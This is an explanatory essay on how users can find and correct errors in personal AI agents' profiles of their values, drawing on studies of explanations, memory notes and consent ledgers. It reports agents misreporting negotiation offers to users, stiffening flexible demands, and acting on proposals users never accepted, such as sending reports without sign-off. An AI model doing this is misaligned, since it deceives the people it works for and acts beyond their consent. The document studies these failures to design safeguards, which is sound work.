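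The effect didn't always last. The researchers repeated the experiment 15 times, five times each on cooking, fitness and sports betting, and then had some accounts start watching the topic again. In 11 of the 15 runs, accounts that had only skipped the videos before watching again soon got significantly more of them than accounts that kept skipping. Among accounts that had used the button, this happened in 5 of 15 runs.

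Watching something is evidence of interest, so there is some reason for a feed to show it again. But for a person trying to give up gambling, the button was supposed to prevent exactly that. The shopper has a similar problem if she tells her agent that workers' conditions come first and then buys something cheap when money is short again. An agent that lets recent behaviour override an explicit correction would go back to putting price first. People sometimes fall short of their values, so the agent should ask her before undoing a correction because of a few purchases.

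The automated accounts were more persistent than most people would be, because they rejected every video that the software recognised as being on the topic. In Northeastern University's account of the study (2026), Kaplan recommended using the button but warned that some people's feeds may still fill with videos they don't want. The figures may not stay accurate for long, because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the app were hard to reproduce and their results soon went out of date.

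Controls can also reassure people without helping them. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* cites evidence that people are more satisfied with recommendations when they have some control over them, even if the recommendations become less accurate. User satisfaction therefore doesn't show that a provider's correction controls work. The danger is greater with a personal agent, because a user may save an edit, assume she has fixed the problem and stop checking, even if the agent behaves as before.

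### Helping people notice

Alerts like Habermolt's weekly email save users attention by directing them to a few actions. They would catch more errors if they didn't depend on the agent's own notes. For example, an agent could flag any decision for which it lacks relevant information and has to fall back on general principles. Fell's agents had no information about their users' cars when they answered the question about charging. The provider can also see patterns that users can't. If 36 agents open with the same words, the provider could check with their users. But alerts catch only the kinds of error that someone has thought to look for.

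Random sampling doesn't have that limitation. Suppose that the shopper's agent misrepresents her in one decision out of 20 and that she reviews one randomly chosen decision a week. The chance that she sees no errors in a year is 0.95^52, or about 7%. If she recognises only half of the errors she sees, the chance that she notices none is about 27%. She is more likely to recognise errors if the agent asks what she would have chosen before revealing what it did, because Fell's participants sometimes drifted towards an answer once they had read it. The agent's explanation can also sway her, so it should come last.

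Another approach is to ask the user at the moment of action, as a topic interview does. This works only if the agent tells her the truth about what is happening. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some, an agent had only written instructions, while in others it could consult its user, played by another language model, and needed her consent to the final deal. Having a user available raised her side's payout by 13.7% on average. Talking with her only before the bargaining began produced about half of that gain.

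But in about 13% of the negotiations with a user, the agent misreported events to her, for instance by telling her that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents also presented flexible wishes to the other side as fixed demands in 17.4% of negotiations with a user, compared with 2.9% when no user was present. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and her agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Habermolt's users kept correcting this same exaggeration, but here the user couldn't see it because she had no access to the agents' conversation.

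The misreporting had no measurable connection with the payout, and the hardened demands had only a weak one, so a user who judged her agent by the payout would probably have missed both. When the simulated user approved everything, replying only with phrases like "I'll leave it to you", the payout gain disappeared, but agents still misled or pressured her in 8.6% of negotiations. Real users may behave differently, but a provider could still reduce the risk by having ordinary software copy the other side's offer onto the approval screen, so that the user doesn't depend on her agent's summary.

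Independent test cases would check the profile before the agent acts on it. Fell's final survey could serve as a model. The user answers some new questions, the agent answers them without seeing her answers, and software compares the two. A good score is much better evidence that the agent knows this particular person if the questions divide people. If 90% of people would answer a question the same way, an agent that knows nothing about its user can score 90% by giving the majority answer. On questions that divide people evenly, the same agent would get about half right and would have only about a 1% chance of getting at least 9 out of 10.

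The test should repeat some questions a few weeks later to allow for unstable views. If the user repeats her earlier answer only eight times out of ten, it would be unreasonable to demand that the agent match her more often. Fell suggests letting agents act only in areas where they have shown good alignment, and presenting them as well-informed advisers elsewhere. The participants would probably have accepted this, since they all initially wanted an agent that advised them and acted only with permission. But they also wanted to avoid the chore of managing their energy use, so one can't expect them to take many tests.

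### Silence and satisfaction

The number of revisions doesn't show why the 83 Habermolt users who never revised an opinion left their opinions alone. They may have been happy with their agents, but some may never have opened the emails. Others may have read an opinion that wasn't quite theirs and decided that correcting it wasn't worth the trouble, which is reasonable when little depends on the opinion.

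Inaction can be a misleading sign of what people want. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites a 2021 internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When the numbers were visible by default, only 0.72% of people chose to hide them. When they were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. If everyone who left the setting alone were content with it, more than 99% of people would prefer visible counts according to the first figure, but at most 65% according to the second. Many people who left it alone must have been indifferent or unaware that they had a choice.

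To find out whether people who have never corrected their agent are satisfied or just haven't noticed its errors, a provider would have to ask them. For each person, it could pick one of the agent's past actions at random, ask what they would have wanted, and then show them what the agent did. If they objected to only one action in 100, their silence would mostly mean that they were satisfied, but not if they objected to one in five. Asking whether they had already known of the error would separate those who missed it from those who hadn't bothered to correct it. The actions have to be chosen at random because the riskiest ones, which Habermolt's emails deliberately pick out, would make an agent look worse than it is.

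A provider could build on Mozilla's use of a dead button by giving some volunteers a correction button that works and others one that does nothing, and telling them afterwards which they had. If both groups were equally satisfied, the provider would know that it couldn't use satisfaction to judge whether the button worked.

A provider could survey 1,000 users with just one question each and measure an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

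## Which explanations help people find an error?

A user who asks her agent how it understands her can find only the errors that its answer reveals. The shopping agent could describe her in plain language ("puts low price first"), map the topics she has talked about with links to the chats, or chart her scores on a standard list of values. It could also answer new questions as if it were her, print a log of its reasoning, or give a counterfactual, such as that it would have bought Shirt B if both shirts had cost the same. Several research teams have shown people explanations like these, but they mostly measured people's opinions of the explanations, and a person can feel well understood by an agent that has misunderstood her.

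### Twenty people judge their portraits

The most detailed evidence comes from Yun and colleagues, who had 20 participants compare a model's predictions of their values with their own questionnaire answers. This comparison was the last part of a longer interview using the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT), which covers how an AI might extract someone's values from conversation, imitate the person, and explain its conclusions.

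For about a month, the participants texted with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to behave like a good friend and gave it no instructions about values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, about their jobs, relationships, dinners and video games. They were all in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks, so older or more traditional people might have reacted differently.

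In the interview, participants first saw a map of all the topics they had discussed, about 110 per person, sorted into areas of life such as work and leisure. They could click on a topic to see the messages behind it. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate, but several noticed that it was partial. One pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the AI would base its whole impression of her on her job. Another compared herself to the moon, which only shows us one side. A map like this, with dates added, would show the shopper that most of the evidence about price came from one bad year and that she had never mentioned factory workers, but it wouldn't show her what the agent had concluded.

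Participants then read imitations of themselves. Four versions of a model answered five questions as if they were the participant. One question was about wealth and one was about community versus individual freedom. The participants had written the other three themselves, as things they would ask a possible friend. The versions worked from different material: the chats, the participant's questionnaire scores, a random set of values, or the opposite of what the model took the person to be. Without knowing which was which, participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The average ratings were:

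| Imitation based on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The chat-based version scored highest overall, but its lead over the questionnaire version was small for a group of 20, and it scored slightly lower on wealth. The random version had no information about the participants' values, yet it scored close to 3.5, the middle of the scale. Some people gave it middling scores because its answers were pleasant and general enough to suit anyone. An answer that sounds a bit like the user is therefore not evidence that the agent has learned her values.

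The ratings also combined what an answer said with how it sounded. Yun and colleagues allowed this because people in their pilot tests judged both at once, but a version could copy someone's habit of opening with "hmm", get their opinion wrong, and still score well. Tone could also reveal which version was the opposite. In one published example, the opposite version wrote "I would posit", which few people would text to a friend. Two participants rated both their own imitation and its opposite highly because each answer expressed something they believed.

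Even so, sample answers are very good at revealing errors that a general description hides. The shopper might not object to "price-conscious" in a profile, but she would probably object to a sample answer that said "I'd never pay extra because of how a shirt was made."

Participants then saw charts of 19 values, and five preferred the AI's chart to the one based on their own questionnaire answers. One realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that the AI had expressed stronger opinions for her than she had herself. A provider that assumes questionnaire answers are correct would have counted these differences as mistakes by the AI.

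Across all the questions, 64% of the AI's ratings were within one point of the participant's own on the six-point scale. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two ratings picked at random would be that close 44% of the time.

A chart can help a user find what is missing from her profile, because it lists every value in the theory, including those she has never mentioned. But the model guessed scores for values that users had not discussed. It gave one man 2 out of 6 for caring about his country's security and stability, mainly because the subject had never come up, while he had given himself 5. Leaving such values blank would have made the chart more informative.

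Finally, participants could read a log with the model's answer to each of the 57 questions, its reasoning, and how confident it was. The chart could show an error only as a gap between two numbers, but the log showed how the model had reached its answer. One man found that the AI had given him a lower score for wanting to be wealthy partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch. A woman could see which of her remarks the model had misread. She had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist, and the model concluded from this, with 95% confidence, that avoiding shame was extremely important to her. She had rated it 3 out of 6 and said that she didn't really care what others thought of her.

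Afterwards, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and 7 thought it can have values of its own. Yun and colleagues distinguish perceived alignment, a person's sense that the AI has understood her values, from actual alignment, which requires that it really has. A persuasive explanation can increase perceived alignment without changing actual alignment, so they treat what participants said as evidence only of perceived alignment. The question was also about AI in general, so some of the 13 may have had reservations about their own portraits.

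### Profiles that people can edit

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), people could both judge and change a system's description of them. The system, Tempo, took screenshots of 14 people's computer use for a week and inferred their long-term goals. It grouped what happened on screen into actions, actions into activities, and activities into goals, so a user who doubted a goal could trace it back to the evidence.

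One of the researchers found an error in Tempo's account of him by checking the evidence behind it. Tempo had inferred that he was trying to build his professional visibility, partly from an activity it labeled "community engagement". When he opened that activity, he found messages about ethics paperwork and the logistics of a paper. He removed the activity, and Tempo merged the visibility goal with another about doing reliable research. He would have struggled to find those few messages among hundreds of screenshots.

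The participants tried editing both with this hierarchy and with a simpler view that showed each goal beside the raw screenshots. With the hierarchy, 93% said they had enough insight into how the system had reached its conclusions, compared with 43% with the simpler view. One said of the simpler view, "I don't know how to edit the goal based on what you've captured." The two views showed different goals, inferred by different versions of the system, so the hierarchy may not be the only reason for the difference. But participants rated about 80% of the goals from each version as accurate, so better goals probably don't explain all of it.

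Some participants knew that a goal was wrong but couldn't say what the right one was, and wanted the system to suggest a few alternatives. The shopper may also find it easier to say that price isn't what matters most to her than to say what does. A short list of options would help her, as long as it included "none of these".

Plain-language profiles are easier to read, but checking one can take more time than most people would give a shopping agent. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a research assistant that infers a scientist's interests, style and opinions from papers the person selects. Each statement in the profile comes with quotations from those papers, and the user can edit it or switch it off. Of the 21 people who tested the assistant, 20 spent about 45 minutes each reviewing their profiles, and one spent the whole 90-minute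 session doing so.

Before the interviews, the team tested the assistant on invented users, and a language model judged that 97% of the profile statements agreed with the papers they cited. Real users were satisfied with only 73% of what they reviewed, which included suggested actions and finished reports as well as profiles. Some profile statements applied a claim to all of a person's work when it was true of only one or two papers. Others took the form "you are X, not Y" when the person was Y. As with the shopper's receipts, a quotation can be genuine and still not support a conclusion about the person.

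Balepur and colleagues asked four language models to predict which outputs users had disliked, given the users' papers and some examples of past complaints. None did better than always guessing the most common answer. A provider therefore can't assume that a second model will catch the errors a user would notice.

An error may keep affecting the results a user gets even after she finds and corrects it. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) rebuilt a film recommender that predicts a person's ratings from a plain-language profile. When they replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime and mystery thrillers, predicted ratings on a five-point scale rose by 0.09 for crime films and 0.06 for romances, a difference that could be due to chance. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

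The recommender did respond to the profile, but mostly as a clue to how generously the person rates films of any kind. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this to its training data, which included only films that people had chosen and reviewed, and so had no examples of a mismatch between a person and a film. An agent built on a large language model processes a profile differently, and the shopper's edit might work. She can't tell from the text and has to check what the agent buys.

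People's approval of a profile is also a poor guide to how well it works. *SciNUP* (Arustashvili and Balog, 2025) cites an earlier music study that found only a weak correlation between how representative listeners found a profile and how good the resulting recommendations were. A user might approve of "loves discovering new artists" because she wishes it were true, then skip every new artist the service plays her.

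### Letting the user ask "what if?"

A counterfactual shows what the agent would do, so it avoids some of these problems. But many counterfactuals are true at once. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who was turned down for service jobs after taking personality tests that, according to a lawsuit, worked against people with certain mental health conditions. Suppose a better test score, more work experience, or a PhD would each have got him an interview. Only the test score gives him grounds for a complaint, but the company could choose to tell him only about the PhD.

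Changing one feature at a time can also miss the problem. A system might still reject an applicant if only her race were changed to white or only her sex to male, but accept her if both were changed. In the shirt example, the agent's weights give Shirt A a score of 0.81 and Shirt B a score of 0.58. A sale that raised Shirt B's price rating to 0.8 would bring its score to 0.79, and faster delivery that raised its delivery rating to 0.9 would bring its score to 0.62. Neither change alone would put Shirt B ahead, but both together would, at 0.83. Three features can be changed in 7 combinations and ten features in 1,023, which is too many for anyone to read.

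Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the model. People know their own circumstances, and letting them choose stops the decision-maker from picking convenient counterfactuals. The number is limited because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or extract private information from it. A personal agent could allow more questions than a bank, since the user would mostly be exploring data about herself.

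The shopper could use her questions as test cases by writing down what she would want the agent to buy before she sees each answer. In the table below, the first three answers follow from the agent's weights and the last two are invented.

| Her question | What she would want | What the agent would buy | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if both shirts cost the same? | Shirt B | Shirt B, by 0.86 to 0.81 | The agent gives some weight to workers |
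| What if Shirt A came from the worst factory there is? | Shirt B | Shirt A, by 0.79 to 0.58 | No labour record is bad enough to rule out Shirt A |
| What if Shirt B had the fastest possible delivery? | Shirt B | Shirt A, by 0.81 to 0.64 | Slow delivery isn't the reason |
| What if you ignored last year's receipts? | Shirt B | Shirt B | The error comes from the year when money was tight |
| What if I needed printer paper? | The cheapest | The cheapest | Price can come first for some purchases |

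From these answers, she knows to ask for more weight on labour standards when she buys clothes, less reliance on last year, and no change for printer paper. She would have learned much less from five questions about price. Huang and Grote suggest either starting with the most likely explanation or spreading the questions over different subjects. Spreading them seems better for someone who has no idea what went wrong.

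To answer, the software has to make the choice again with the changed inputs. If the shopper only asks a language model what it would have done, she gets a prediction, and the predicted behaviour may be more considerate than the model's real behaviour. The software should also repeat each choice several times, because a model's answers vary by chance. A surprising result doesn't have to prove that the agent was wrong, since Huang and Grote argue that evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough to start a review.

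Their proposal is philosophical, and they haven't tested it on users. They acknowledge its main weakness, which is that a person contesting a decision may not know what to ask, just as a patient with an unexplained headache knows her habits but not which of them matters. They recommend case workers, who would know the system and suggest useful questions. This is practical when someone is applying for a mortgage, but not when they are buying a shirt. An agent could suggest questions itself, but if it has wrongly inferred that the user cares most about price, it might suggest only questions about discounts.

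Some errors take less work to find. Huang and Grote point out that if a bank has recorded someone's debts wrongly, a counterfactual will reveal the mistake only by luck, while showing her the record and asking whether it is correct will reveal it directly. Likewise, if an agent has mistaken a woman's purchases for her daughter's, it should show the daughter the list.

### When an explanation is too convincing

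An AI portrait of one man's values gave him 2 out of 6 for caring about his country's security. The explanation in the log, which the model had written in his voice, said this was "not really something I think about". When he read it, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have been right, but the model had inferred this from his not mentioning the subject in a month of small talk, when most people have little reason to bring up national security. He seemed ready to give up his own answer because the explanation was well worded.

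*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), which looks back on the same study, reports that other participants also revised their view of themselves on the spot. Several noticed that they were deferring to the AI even as they did it, so knowing about the effect evidently doesn't prevent it.

An explanation can also shift the question from what users value to what they do, without their noticing. One woman had rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, and the model gave her 2. After reading its reasons, she thought the difference was fair, because she cared about nature but wasn't doing much for it. But she had been asked how important nature was to her, not what she did about it. The shopping agent could make the same shift by arguing that someone who really cared about factory workers would have paid more last year. The shopper might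 feel caught out and agree, even though the argument rests on the same receipts that misled the agent.

Flattery can have the same effect. Sapkota and colleagues report that several of Tempo's users accepted goals without checking the evidence because the system had told them something they found validating. The shopper is less likely to dispute "You are careful with money and never buy on impulse" than "puts low price first", because the first is more flattering.

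Some people who change their minds are right to do so. The participants who had misread the questionnaire learned something from the AI's interpretation, and they could check its explanation against the wording of the question. The man with the kebab could also check the evidence, and he laughed at it. Specific evidence helps users even when it is bad, because they can see that it is bad. They can't test an explanation that offers only a plausible account of their character.

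Explanations can also be too general to help people find an error. The research assistant built by Balepur and colleagues told some scientists things that are true of nearly everyone in their field, such as that they list their contributions. A provider could test for this by mixing a user's explanation with those of four other people and asking her to pick out her own. If users succeed only about one time in five, as they would by guessing, the explanations aren't specific to them.

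Yun and colleagues recommend adding friction, meaning features that make the user stop and think. The agent would give reasons against its conclusion as well as for it, show how uncertain it is, quote the chats it relied on, and ask for the user's opinion before giving its own. They didn't test these features, but their study shows why the last one matters. We know the man moved away from his original answer because he wrote down a 5 before reading the explanation. An agent should likewise save the user's first answer and show it to her again before she confirms a change.

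A provider could also measure how persuasive its explanations are by changing some volunteers' scores at random and having the model argue for each false score as fluently as for the real ones. It would tell the volunteers about the changes afterwards. If they accepted the false scores about as often as the real ones, the provider could not use their agreement as evidence that a profile was right.

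### Matching the explanation to the error

No single format reveals every kind of error. The pairings below are the ones that this evidence best supports.

| Error | Most useful explanation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False item | Plain-language profile, with a log that quotes the evidence | Genuine quotations can support a wrong conclusion |
| Outdated item | Topic map with dates | Doesn't show what the agent concluded |
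| True item applied too widely | Her own counterfactuals about different purchases | Covers only the situations she thinks of |
| Value too strong or too weak | Value chart, then sample answers | A familiar tone can hide a wrong opinion |
| Missing value | Value chart with blanks for values she hasn't discussed | Includes only the values on a standard list |
| Model's default | Sample answers, compared across many users' agents | Only the provider can make the comparison |
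| Accurate profile that the agent ignores | Counterfactuals that rerun real choices | Doesn't show why the agent ignored it |

A plain-language profile is probably the best place to start, because anyone can read it and it points to something the user can change. The test cases should come next, since they are the only format here that would show whether the change made a difference.

None of these studies tested the pairings directly. Yun and colleagues showed every participant the same formats in the same order, so the map may have helped someone who spotted a mistake in the chart. Sapkota and colleagues compared two views of different goals, and Balepur and colleagues showed their profiles in only one format.

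A proper comparison would begin with profiles that users had already checked. Researchers would insert one known error into each, show each user a single format, and count how many people found the error. They would also need to count how often people "corrected" something that was right, because users would also find more errors if a format made them suspicious of everything. To distinguish a format that reveals 70% of errors from one that reveals 50%, they would need about 90 people for each format, more than these three studies had in total.

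## What happens inside the agent after a correction?

Suppose the shopper has found the error and told her agent, "I care most about how the workers are treated, not about price." For this correction to affect her next purchase, the agent has to record it, find it again when she needs a shirt, and use it to choose one. Any of these steps can fail, and she can't tell from the result which one did, because she gets Shirt A again in each case.

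### Writing it down

Agents rarely store a user's words as they are. A language model reads the conversation and decides which notes to add, change or delete, and its rules may be cautious. *MemSkill* (2026) describes a system that improves such rules through experience. Its starting rule for deletion is to remove a note only on explicit evidence and to do nothing if uncertain. Under that rule, the model might well keep the note "puts low price first" after the user says "I'm not really that bothered about price."

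The form of a remark also affects whether an agent keeps it. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present PASB, a benchmark of 1,600 tasks that tests what agents do with a user's dubious claims. They tested 16 models, each in both Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a scripted user made a claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation but kept the agent's notes, started a new chat, and asked three questions to which the claim could be relevant. In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and recommended cataloguing and keeping everything, a method called "Sentimental Archiving". When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, without mentioning the method, the agent wrote one that included cataloguing every item.

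The researchers gave each claim several forms, including a passing opinion and a procedure for future tasks. Hermes Agent saved 23% of the opinions and 57% of the procedures, while OpenClaw saved 7% of the opinions and 77% of the procedures. Corrections may well follow the same pattern, although the benchmark didn't test this. If so, "I think workers matter more than price" could be lost when the chat ends, while "From now on, check how the maker treats its workers before you buy me clothes" would probably be saved.

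Saving a claim to notes can also change its meaning. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, as a stable preference, a background fact or a procedure. In 25.0%, it dropped any sign that the claim came from the user. OpenClaw's profile recorded one user's opinion that bankruptcy is a strategic "reset button" as part of the user's business background and philosophy. The shopper's remark about shirts could similarly turn into "User is an ethical consumer", which also covers her groceries and furniture.

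Even a well-written note may not last, because many agents keep rewriting their notes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) followed a notebook kept by GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, for a user whose favourite cosmetics brand was VelvetEssence. The notebook recorded the brand as a skincare store. When asked about cosmetics, the model named MoonAura, a neighbour's favourite, because only the note about MoonAura contained the word "cosmetics". Later, a single update deleted 86 notes and left 5, none of which mentioned VelvetEssence. Newer models may keep better notebooks, but a user who checked her correction in the first week would have no reason to check again later, so she could miss its deletion.

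### Taking back a claim

In PASB, the agent's later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it hadn't. These figures average four signs of reliance, such as siding with the claim or treating it as fact. Saving the claim may not explain the whole gap, because an agent that readily agrees with a claim is more likely both to save it and to repeat it. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points among runs of the same task, and 25.3 points among runs with the same model and framework.

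The newest models do much better, saving fewer dubious claims and repeating fewer of them. Under Hermes Agent, the overall rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol, and under OpenClaw it fell from 53.5% to 12.7%. But across the latest models from four developers, a saved claim still more than doubled the rate, from 16.8% to 40.8%.

Mao and colleagues then tried to repair the damage in only one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often its answers on the same subject relied on the claim after two turns of correction.

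| | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Asking the agent to change its note worked about twice as well as taking the claim back in conversation. Both effects look small partly because MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, so the other runs had no note to fix. Across all tasks, editing the note lowered the rate to roughly that of runs where the agent had saved nothing, which is about the most we could expect from repairing notes. Strongly instructing the agent not to save the claim worked equally well.

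About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after the editing. The agents may have written a correction next to the claim, which helps unless a later rewrite drops the correction and keeps the claim. A user who can open the notes would do better to delete the claim herself and check that it is gone.

PASB uses dubious claims, so an agent passes by ignoring what the user said. But the shopper wants her agent to rely on what she says about her values. The benchmark is therefore more relevant to removing the note "puts low price first" than to how agents handle values in general. Treating every note as unverified had the best result in the table, but it would be a poor policy for her because it would weaken the corrected note along with the wrong ones.

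### Suggestions that the user never accepted

Some wrong notes start with the agent's own suggestions. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Grounding Awareness, the ability to distinguish what a user has agreed to from what the agent merely proposed. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, and placed each one in a history of 18 conversations. In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free, and the user either agrees or changes the subject. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept if the user agreed to the arrangement, and otherwise ask first.

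The agent got credit only if it handled both versions in a pair correctly, so an agent that always acted or always asked scored nothing. Four small, fast models, each tried with four memory systems, got at most 23% of the pairs right. When given the entire conversation history instead, they scored between 3% and 14%.

The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes Agent and the open-source OpenJarvis, which got between 6% and 21% of pairs right. The agents' notes help explain why. The agents had recorded 86% to 100% of the unaccepted proposals that remained in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user. In a similar case from the memory-system tests, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replied by asking when a passport expired. The memory system LangMem stored the suggestion as a preference for author-narrated audiobooks. All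 four models followed that preference when buying the next audiobook, and one explained that its choice was "per your preference".

The shopper's profile could have gone wrong in the same way. If her agent once offered to always look for the cheapest option, and she replied with a question about her parcel, a note listing this as her preference would look like something she had said. She might not dispute it, since people don't remember every remark they made last year.

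### Finding and using the right note

Chen and colleagues traced where the evidence about the user's response got lost. With LangMem, 46% of the errors arose when the system wrote to memory, while with another system, A-Mem, 55% arose in retrieval. A-Mem had stored usable evidence for 94% of the pairs but retrieved it for none of them. Memory systems usually search for text that resembles the current request, and replies like "Yes, do that" or "No, that's wrong" don't resemble a request about anything. A correction that names its subject is therefore more likely to be retrieved.

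Models also made mistakes when they had the relevant evidence. These mistakes made up 47% of errors with a third system, MemOS, and 71% when the models had the full history. In one scenario, an assistant said it would start sending market reports to clients without sign-off. The user ignored this and asked about a basketball game. All four models sent the next report without asking, even when they could read the whole exchange.

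In the benchmark scenario closest to a correction, the user accepts an arrangement and later replaces it. Averaged over the four models, the agents acted correctly in 74% of these cases with the full history, 59% with the best memory system and 40% with the worst.

Adding a correction without removing the old note is risky, because the agent may still follow the old one. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow a preference that the user has updated. With the memory system Mem0, the small model Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time when it retrieved only the updated note, but 26% of the time when it also retrieved the old one. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly 78% of the time with the full conversation and 57% with Mem0, where it followed the outdated preference 41% of the time.

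Telling an agent what it got wrong is safer than prompting it to reconsider by asking "Are you sure?" When Xiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash this question, its average performance fell by 9.9% to 27.7%, depending on the memory setup.

### Keeping a record of what was agreed

Chen and colleagues propose a fix called Grounding Layer, which works with existing models and memory systems. After each session, a model updates a ledger of arrangements. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, where it applies, what it replaced and which part of the conversation supports it. Each entry is also marked as confirmed, limited in scope, pending, revised or rejected. The agent's own proposals stay pending until the user accepts them.

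Before the agent does anything consequential, an "execution gate" looks up the relevant ledger entry and applies fixed rules. The agent may act on a confirmed arrangement, must ask about a pending or rejected one, and must follow the newer version of a revised one. If the action passes, the software searches the original conversation for anything missing from the ledger.

The researchers tried this with two models and five kinds of memory, and the share of pairs handled correctly rose in all ten combinations. With LangMem, that share rose from 17% to 36% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 21% to 51% for Qwen3.8-Flash. Actions without permission fell from 30% to 9% and from 44% to 8%, respectively. The fix is much better at stopping unauthorised actions than at helping agents recognise permission, and many of the remaining failures are probably unnecessary questions.

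It isn't clear how much the ledger contributes. A simpler version without the ledger applied the same rules and could read the old conversations. With MemOS, adding the ledger raised DeepSeek-Flash's score from 27% to 44%, while Qwen's smaller gain could have been due to chance. The design also lets an action go ahead if the gate breaks down, which seems the wrong choice for payments.

Real users seldom give the clear answers that a ledger needs. The researchers found 395 assistant proposals in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them, ignored 24%, and took up another 41% without saying so, for example by asking for the next step. An agent that insisted on explicit consent would have to ask about many pending entries, which is reasonable for purchases but tiresome for the tone of an email.

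The most useful status for the shopper may be "rejected", because an entry recording that she rejected "puts low price first" could stop the agent from inferring it again from the same receipts.

### How much should one correction count?

An agent that learns from behaviour can treat a correction as more evidence. To update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the probability of each explanation by how likely the correction would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

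Suppose the agent is considering two descriptions of the shopper. "Price first" uses the agent's current weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent thinks it 90% likely. "Labour standards first" swaps the weights on price and labour standards, and the agent thinks it 10% likely. The agent picks Coat A from the earlier example, and the shopper tells it to get Coat B instead.

People don't always choose the option that suits them best, so the agent needs a model of how consistently they choose. A common one is

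P(chooses B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of B − score of A)))

where β measures how sharply choices follow the scores. At β = 0 she chooses by coin toss, and at very high values she always takes the higher score. With β = 5, the calculation looks like this:

| | Price first | Labour standards first |
|---|---|---|
| Score of Coat A | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Score of Coat B | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Chance that she would choose B | 0.26 | 0.90 |
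| Probability before any correction | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After one correction | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| After two corrections | 0.42 | 0.58 |

For the first correction, the agent multiplies 0.90 by 0.26 to get 0.23, and 0.10 by 0.90 to get 0.09. The second number is 28% of the total, so the second description now has a probability of 28%. To choose a coat, the agent averages each coat's scores under the two descriptions, weighted by the descriptions' current probabilities. Coat A still scores higher after one correction, at 0.63 to 0.61, but Coat B scores higher after two, at 0.68 to 0.51.

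Her first correction nearly tripled the probability of the right description, but she would see the same coat again and conclude that the agent had ignored her. The agent's caution may be reasonable, since a person might reject one coat because of its colour. The right amount of caution depends on β, which the designer has to choose or estimate. At β = 10, a single correction would have been enough for the agent to show her a different coat.

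In the same calculation, one later purchase of a cheap coat almost cancels her two corrections. Someone who put labour standards first would choose a coat like Coat A only about 10% of the time, compared with 74% for someone who put price first. After one such choice, the agent's probability that she puts labour standards first drops from 0.58 to 0.15. If the agent counts its own purchases as her choices whenever she doesn't return them, its purchases can undo her corrections without her doing anything.

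A plain statement of the user's values should count as stronger evidence than her rejecting a coat. Suppose half of the people who put labour standards first would tell the agent so, but only one in a hundred of those who put price first would say the same. Her statement then raises the agent's probability that she puts labour standards first from 0.10 to 0.85. But if she then chose two cheap coats, the probability would fall to 0.08, and she would have to repeat her statement.

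The alternative is to give the user's edits lasting precedence. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. It infers users' interests from their activity and shows them some of these interests as short phrases, which they can remove or add to. The system stores these edits separately from its inferences. New activity keeps updating the inferences, but an edit overrides them until the user changes it. Under this rule, the shopper's statement would still apply however many cheap coats she bought.

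Meta's figures show why a recommender needs such a rule. When 393 users rated 7,261 of the displayed interests, they called about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had watched without being interested, and 29% were passing interests. The evidence in these cases was genuine, like the shopper's receipts, so a system that kept learning from similar evidence would probably repeat its mistake.

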